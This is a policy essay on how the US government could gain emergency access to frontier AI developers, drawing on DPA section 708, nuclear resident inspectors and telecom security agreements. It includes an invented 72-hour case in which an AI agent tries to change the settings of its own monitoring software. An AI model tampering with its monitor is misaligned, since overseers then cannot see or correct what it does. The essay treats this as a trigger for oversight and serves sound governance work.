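Section 708 of the Defense Production Act is the closest thing American law has to a ready-made emergency agreement with industry. It lets the government organise voluntary agreements among companies that would otherwise risk breaking antitrust law by working together. It is one of the few parts of the Act that do not expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

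The procedure is in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title. The president must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or its preparedness programmes. An official delegated by the president needs the attorney general's approval before consulting companies, and must hold the meetings under published rules and keep a full transcript. An agreement takes effect only after the attorney general finds that nothing less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve its purpose. It expires after five years unless officials renew it.

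Companies that follow the agreement get a defence against antitrust suits, provided the government authorised and actively supervised what they did. They also get a defence against breach-of-contract claims if an emergency action under the agreement was the main cause of the breach. In an AI emergency, three developers might agree to postpone their next training runs for ten days while officials tested a model. Without these defences, they could be sued for conspiring to limit supply, and customers might sue over late products.

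FEMA, the federal disaster agency, used section 708 during the COVID-19 pandemic. Its *Voluntary Agreement Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) covered the manufacture and distribution of medical supplies. Signing it did not commit a company to any particular action. Once a pandemic occurred, FEMA could create a "plan of action" for a specific need, such as protective equipment, and invite suitable companies to sign that too. FEMA therefore had a general agreement that could last for years and specific plans it could activate when needed.

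FEMA also wrote rules for handling companies' data. It would ask only for information a plan needed, and would generally not ask companies to give sensitive information directly to competitors. It would combine and anonymise data before distributing them. A company that left a plan would be asked to sequester what it had learned about the others. An AI agreement could use similar terms to collect developers' speed-up figures and tell each developer only the industry average.

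However, FEMA's pandemic agreement took months to set up. FEMA announced its first public meeting on 12 May 2020 and published the agreement on 17 August, 97 days later. It announced the activation of the protective-equipment plan in December (FEMA (2020)), about seven months after the process began, and four more plans followed in May 2021, according to FEMA's *Pandemic Response Voluntary Agreement Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2021). The law has a shortcut that lets officials skip some consultation and publish the required notices later, but it applies only after an event that "degrades or destroys critical infrastructure". A sudden acceleration in a developer's research would not meet that condition.

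The comparison also fails on access. Section 708 protects companies that cooperate with one another, but it lets officials inspect only the records of that cooperation, not test a product. A company could leave FEMA's agreement with 15 days' notice. A mask manufacturer also reveals much less by reporting its stock than a developer does by opening its best internal model. Section 708 would therefore be most useful alongside an access agreement, when officials need several developers to do the same thing at once. The Energy Department already has its own section 708 rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, but an agency without them would have to write some first.

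### Inspectors who are already there

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps inspectors at nuclear plants all the time, so it doesn't have to get them in during an emergency. Each American plant has at least two resident inspectors, according to the NRC. They visit the control room, read operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, and hear safety concerns from employees. When something goes wrong, they make the agency's first assessment.

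The Code of Federal Regulations' *Inspections* rule gives NRC inspectors "immediate unfettered access" to reactor sites, equivalent to that of regular employees, once they have shown identification and met the site's security and safety rules. Reactor staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. When the NRC was writing its resident-inspector rule, it rejected a proposal to limit inspectors' access to operations involving proprietary information.

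To keep inspectors independent, the commission moves them after at most seven years at a plant and discourages them from joining social activities with its employees. These measures address the form of capture in which regulators come to share the outlook of the people they regulate. They do less about inspectors who hope for a better-paid job with the company, which is another form of capture. AI developers pay far more than the government, so a similar program for AI would probably need a waiting period before an inspector could work for a developer.

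The resident inspector programme took years to build, growing from a pilot in 1974 to full coverage of operating plants in 1981 (Union of Concerned Scientists, *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*). Responding to one emergency can also take staff away from preparing for the next. The commission meant to have 49 inspectors at resident sites by the end of September 1979 but had only 40, partly because it had sent staff to deal with the accident at Three Mile Island (NRC).

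The commission's inspectors have legal power over nuclear plants because operating a reactor requires a licence. No American agency has that kind of power over AI developers. A reactor is also easier to inspect, because it stays in one place and engineers agree on how to measure its danger. An inspector in an AI developer's office could be far from the data centre where the important work was running, and might not recognise a breakthrough if they saw one.

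*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, therefore treats bank supervision, most of which happens remotely, as the better comparison. Its example is the US Federal Reserve, which in 2014 had 15 to 20 staff assigned to each of the eight largest bank groups. At that rate, supervising the three to six American companies that the essay places at the frontier would take 45 to 120 people, fewer than the roughly 150 resident inspectors the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission employs.

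### Security agreements with telecoms companies

Telecoms companies make detailed security promises to the US government because they need licences from it. A company that wants to land an undersea cable in the United States, for example, must get a licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). A group of security agencies known as Team Telecom reviews the application and can recommend granting the licence on condition that the company keeps to a security agreement. Google and Meta both signed such agreements for a cable linking the United States with Taiwan and the Philippines (Department of Justice, *Team Telecom Recommends FCC Grant Google and Meta Licenses for Undersea Cable*).

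The agreements contain practical terms that an AI agreement could copy. In a letter to the Department of Homeland Security, AT&T (2019) promised to name a security contact who would appear in person within 72 hours of a request, in a classified setting if necessary. The department could object to AT&T's choice and order a background check. Seventy-two hours is far too long to wait when an AI company is accelerating rapidly, but the clause means officials will know whom to call.

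A telecoms company that breaks its promises risks losing its licence, but AI developers have no equivalent licence to lose. The government could attach similar terms to other things developers want, such as export licences or federal land for data centres, but it could then be accused of using those approvals to make unrelated demands. Salgado argues in *Undersea Cables, Hyperscalers, and National Security* that Team Telecom has used the licensing process to impose conditions that have nothing to do with licensing cables. Similarly, a developer that needed permission for a power line could end up negotiating over its internal models.

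Team Telecom also shows how long an informal arrangement can last. Oriishi notes that the executive branch had been advising the FCC on these licences for over twenty years before an executive order formalised the group in April 2020.

### An invented case: the first 72 hours

In this fictional case, an American developer called Corvane uses an unreleased model for its own research and has no plans to sell it. At 6 pm on a Friday, a weekly report shows that AI agents completed 60% of the company's research tasks without human review, up from 35% a month earlier. The same day, an agent tried to change the settings of the software that monitors it. Under the design described above, these are two separate triggers.

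| Time | With a prepared agreement | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0, Friday 6 pm | Corvane's duty manager notifies the agency, and automatic deletion stops | The duty manager emails a vice-president, who has left for the weekend |
| Hour 4, Friday 10 pm | Officials have interviewed two engineers by secure video | Nobody outside the company knows |
| Hour 6, midnight | Two senior officials declare tier 2 | A scheduled program erases the oldest agent transcripts |
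| Hour 18, Saturday noon | Officials receive 90 days of compute logs, which show that agents' share of the chips rose from 30% to 55% in a month | The vice-president calls the company's lawyers, who ask whether telling officials would endanger its trade secrets |
| Hour 30, Saturday midnight | Testers start using the internal model; Corvane objects to a request for its next training plan | Managers decide to start the next training run early |
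| Hour 40, Sunday 10 am | The arbitrator lets officials see the run's size and start date, but not its method | An engineer phones a friend at the agency, who has no authority to ask for records |
| Hour 63, Monday 9 am | The model has completed 31 of 40 research tasks, against 14 for its predecessor | The agency's lawyers start drafting a confidentiality agreement |
| Hour 72, Monday 6 pm | Corvane agrees that a person will approve every change to its monitoring software, and officials arrange to observe the next run | The new run has started, and officials have a draft contract and one person's account |

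In the second version, the officials are just as able and willing, but they spend the weekend unaware of the problem and Monday negotiating terms they could have settled a year earlier. State law might eventually produce a report, but probably too late to affect the next training run. The White House could restrict foreign access to the model, as it did with Anthropic's in June, but it still wouldn't know what Corvane's agents were doing.

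The prepared version depends on an honest duty manager. If Corvane had kept quiet, officials might have learned nothing until the next monthly certificate, up to 31 days later, and then only if the executive who signed it told the truth. The agreement also did not stop the next training run, although it let officials find out about the run before it started, so they could ask for changes or seek a legal power to delay it.

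### Proposals for standing access

Most published proposals favour standing access over access only in emergencies, because someone must first detect the emergency. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring regular reports on how much AI research is automated and how fast it is progressing. They also suggest that independent evaluators test models before internal deployment, or work inside some companies as auditors or supervisors. They propose preparing emergency plans in advance and activating them as evidence emerges.

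*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* goes further, drawing on work by the legal scholar Peter Wills. Supervisors could demand almost any document, attend internal meetings and question staff. Wills would also let them block, delay or reverse a model's deployment.

The essay predicts that supervisors will have little interest in training algorithms, which are commercially sensitive. That seems mistaken for AI research automation, because officials would be looking for advances such as a new training method that does the same job with a tenth of the computing power. They wouldn't need the code, but they would need to know how large the improvement was and whether AI had found it.

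Other proposals concern what the government must be able to do. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) covers the information and powers officials would need in a crisis, such as the locations of major data centres and the ability to shut one down quickly. Mengesha and colleagues tested government capabilities against imagined disasters and judged that, in most cases, officials could not use them in time without preparation. They rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities on their list. Some scenarios in which people lost control of AI required as many as 12 of those 13, with no substitutes, so one missing capability could make the whole response fail. They rated each capability at most twice and regard the results as illustrative.

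### Can anyone enforce it?

A sceptic would say that an emergency clause will fail just when it is needed, because a developer with a dangerous lead has the most reason to break it. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor points out that the June 2026 executive order doesn't specify how the government might obtain a model if the developer declines to take part. Lawfare considered three national security laws that might let a president impose vetting and quickly dismissed all but the Defense Production Act. No court has settled how far that law applies to AI testing.

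An emergency agreement would work best with a statute behind it. A short law could require every developer above a certain size to have an agreement with the responsible agency, set minimum terms, apply default terms to any developer that refused to sign, and let a judge order compliance within a day. Congress could leave out the technical details, which would soon be out of date. Judges would also have a clear document to enforce, which is easier than deciding overnight whether the Defense Production Act of 1950 covers model weights.

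The clause would still have some value without a statute. Most people at a company are not trying to deceive the government, and an engineer who knows that the agreement requires a call within the hour can make the call without asking a vice-president. The clause would also make a refusal a plain breach of a signed promise, which officials could take to Congress or a court as evidence that they needed stronger powers.

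### Abuse by the government

An administration could use emergency access to punish a company it disliked or help one it favoured. The export order against Anthropic came ten days after the White House promised a voluntary scheme, and the Center for American Progress argues that the order signalled to developers that the scheme was not truly voluntary. ARI, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, says the administration regularly prevents releases "based on unspecified criteria" (ARI, 2026). Chan and colleagues, who support stronger powers, accept that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow research at every company except its favourite.

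Written triggers help by allowing officials to act only on listed conditions, which gives them less freedom than they have now. The same triggers should apply to every developer that signs, and the agency should publish how many times it has activated each tier, without naming companies. Requiring signatures from two departments offers some protection against one angry official, but little against a president who can dismiss both signatories.

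Outside overseers are meant to fill that gap, but their independence needs legal protection. AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence* describes how a series of executive orders in 2025 weakened the NRC, which Congress had set up to be shielded from political influence. Section 708 relies on the attorney general and the head of the Federal Trade Commission to watch for abuse, and the FTC head now also helps lead Trump's Super Intelligence Force. A better panel would include people whom the president can't remove, such as a retired judge chosen jointly by the government and the developer, and experts named by Democrats and Republicans in Congress. They would all need security clearances, which the executive branch grants, so the agreement should require the government to clear them before the agreement takes effect.

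### Moving abroad and hiding the signs

A developer could try to escape the agreement by moving its most sensitive research to another country. It could copy weights abroad in minutes, but moving thousands of researchers or a large data centre would take much longer, and it would need enough chips there. The agreement should apply wherever the company works. FEMA's pandemic agreement covered every subsidiary and affiliate in which a participant had at least 50% control, and an AI agreement could also cover rented computing power. A new company formed under foreign law would still not be covered, which is an argument for similar agreements among allies.

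A developer could hide the triggers more easily than it could move. It could split a project among several teams so that no single team crossed the threshold, or stop measuring how much research its agents do. The agreement can require the measurements, and a protected channel would let employees report directly to the agency, as they can to resident inspectors at nuclear plants. Many researchers would probably have to stay silent to conceal a major acceleration, and some of them have already asked the government to prepare for such an event.

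Regular drills would make hiding harder still. The agency would activate tier 1 or 2 without warning several times a year and time how long the developer took to stop deletion, produce its logs and connect the testers. A company that needed four days to find its logs in a drill could fix the problem before a real emergency, and officials would learn what normal activity looked like. Frequent drills would also make real activations less conspicuous, because most employees would assume they were another exercise. If inspectors visited only in emergencies, competitors could infer from a visit that a company had made a breakthrough, and speed up their own work.
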